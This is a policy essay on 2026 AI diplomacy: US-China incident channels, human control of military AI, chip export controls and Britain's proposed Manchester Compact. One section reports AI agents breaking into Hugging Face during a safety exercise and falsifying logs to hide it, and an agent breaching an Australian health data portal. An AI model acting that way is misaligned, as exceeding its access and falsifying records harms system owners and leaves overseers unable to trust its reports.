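Some of the work still to be done is domestic. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

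Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods would help them set thresholds later.

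Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

This promise goes well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024. It also looks like a change from February 2026, when neither country signed a voluntary declaration on military AI that 35 other countries supported at a conference in Spain. But no written statement from the Shenzhen talks includes the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments have not defined a major operation or said how much a person would have to do. An officer who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour might count as "involved". Neither side could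 easily check whether the other was complying.

Trump's other statements that day seem to conflict. He told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI rules for safety and would work together on reasonable ones. These positions are compatible if Trump accepts bargains between two leaders and objects only to international bodies. Even so, China's account of the meeting, summarised in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), describes no specific safety mechanism.

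The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By 4 December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place, and no results were known. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

A separate military agreement has also moved slowly. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing accidents and communicating in a crisis. Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. But they had not finished the memorandum by early December, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Preventing accidents between ships and aircraft is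 an old problem, so rapid progress in AI can't be the main reason for the delay.

### Chip controls

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Chinese companies got around the rules by renting computing power in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met.

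China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. On 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of creating a "technological iron curtain", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The new export controls had reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models.

Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says hackers are using in attacks. If he is right, chip controls could allow time to improve defences. The controls might also make a later agreement more attractive to China, because the United States could offer to relax them. Trump has suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. This is a weak offer because it would leave China permanently a generation behind.

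The controls slow China now, but they also give it more reason to make its own chips. Alibaba says it is training its next flagship model on chips designed in-house, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. As China makes more of its own chips, a treaty that relies on counting chips will depend more on what Chinese manufacturers disclose, which could make compliance harder to check.

Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that could be used for hacking. Neither government wants such tools to spread to everyone, a shared interest similar to the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But each government also suspects the other of hacking, which makes it harder to act on that interest.

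### Did the 2026 incidents change governments' positions?

In 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without permission. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

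In May, before these incidents became public, Bessent described the planned US-China talks mainly as a way to keep models away from non-state actors. After the September summit, he also mentioned agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The incident channel was new as well. Triolo thinks an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it.

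The timing suggests that the incidents influenced what the governments talked about, but they can't explain the decision to start talking, which came first. They also didn't persuade Trump to accept international limits. In September, after some of the disclosures, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

China's stated position changed little. Its government proposed international governance of AI as early as October 2023, and Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. In September and November he said that AI must always remain under human control. China gives up little by supporting rules in general while the United States rejects them, so these statements don't show which limits Xi would accept.

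The response so far resembles the one after Chernobyl, when governments quickly reached only the agreements that required little of them. The 2026 incidents were far less frightening than Chernobyl, and nobody died in the Hugging Face or Australian cases. An American company's software caused both, so neither Washington nor Beijing could blame the other. A worse incident might produce a stronger response, or a much more hostile one if its origin was unclear.

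### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain's position changed more. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, was already planning by September to seek a global agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims:

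- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham relied heavily on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute believes, though it is highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also says that AI improving itself without human involvement has come much closer in recent months. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These figures count reports, so some of the increase may reflect organisations looking harder for AI involvement.

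Burnham hopes to secure the compact at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. At the current rate, AI time horizons will grow about tenfold before then. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit, which would give governments something to discuss well before Manchester.

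The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact. The other members might go ahead anyway, as most of them did when they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 despite an American boycott. But a compact without the United States would leave out the government with authority over most leading AI companies. It would also lose a source of expertise, although the US centre that tests AI models gets only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

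Some companies may be more willing to cooperate than the White House. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before his announcement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, the essay proposes that AI laws require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, and include measures to manage the pace of development. The first three overlap with Burnham's plan, and companies could accept them voluntarily while governments negotiate. Managing the pace would be much harder without an agreement between countries, because a company that slowed down would worry about foreign competitors that did not.

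### Separating AI's pace from trade and politics

The sharpest change in American policy followed the 2024 election. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley and Seoul statements. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and his government rejected the Paris statement three weeks later. The change of government explains this better than Chinese competition does. DeepSeek made that competition look closer when it released its R1 model on the day Trump took office, but the Republican Party had already promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order on AI.

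A change of leader matters less in Britain's case. The government that refused to sign in Paris was also Labour, and one of its complaints was that the statement neglected security, so Burnham's compact is less of a reversal than it seems. He said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July, and he mostly cites recent progress and attacks as evidence. Britain is probably the best example of faster AI progress making a government keener on international rules. However, it has less to lose from limits than the United States, since most of the leading companies are American.

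Trump's shift is the hardest to explain. Between early 2025 and September 2026, he went from rejecting a voluntary statement to creating an incident channel with America's main rival. AI became much more capable in that time, but trade relations also improved. The two countries imposed steep tariffs on each other in 2025, then agreed to a truce that now runs until 10 January 2027.

Trade seems to explain much of the timing, since the first AI dialogue was part of the trade talks. It doesn't explain the subject, because tariff negotiators don't need an alert system for AI accidents. AI talks can also happen without friendly trade relations, since the Geneva meeting in 2024 went ahead while China was protesting against chip controls. A breakdown of the trade truce would be a better test. If the dialogue and the incident channel survived it, that would suggest both governments value them for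 safety and not just as a gesture of goodwill.

Competition in AI is the underlying reason for the chip controls, but the latest rule followed allegations that smugglers were diverting Nvidia chips to China. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says officials in Beijing attribute the latest curbs to divisions within Trump's administration. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, despite their friendship.

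### Testing the arguments about speed, wealth and power

If rapid change makes slow agreements less useful, we would expect states to make quick, modest commitments more often than they agree to binding limits, and they have. The United States and China announced an incident channel only four months after agreeing to hold a dialogue. But the same pattern might well have appeared if AI had advanced more slowly. The partial nuclear test ban took nine years, so three years without a treaty on AI is not unusual. The lack of a treaty shows that diplomacy has not sped up along with AI, but not that AI's speed has made governments less willing to agree.

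Rapid AI progress has made political delays more harmful. American policy may not change much until a new president takes office in January 2029. At the current rate, AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people) will grow about 130-fold by then. Congress could act earlier, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants it to pause advanced AI development. But a treaty would need the president's support.

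Trump's remark about not opening up when you are leading fits the idea that a country concedes less once it expects to win. If China expects to catch up, as McGuire thinks it does, there may be no deal that both countries prefer to racing. But Trump has also pulled the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, neither of which involved a race, so he might reject international rules on AI even if the United States were behind.

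The more alarming prediction is that a country losing ground will attack before it becomes weaker. China has not bombed or openly sabotaged American AI projects, and the two countries' presidents met three times in 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because a lead of one or two years is far from a decisive strategic advantage. China would have the most reason to attack if it expected to lose its ability to defend itself, and neither government behaves as if that were close.

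Nobody can yet test whether great wealth makes states less competitive, because explosive growth has not occurred. The expectation of wealth could affect states sooner, and it seems to make Trump less willing to restrain AI. He told the APEC summit that he would not allow rules that destroyed AI's "tremendous potential". Jones's model leads to a similar conclusion, since a pause gives up more output when growth is faster.

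Leaders also show little sign of planning for the abundance Drexler describes. One of the main economic results of the 2026 summits was a plan to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each country, equal to about 0.1% of annual US output.
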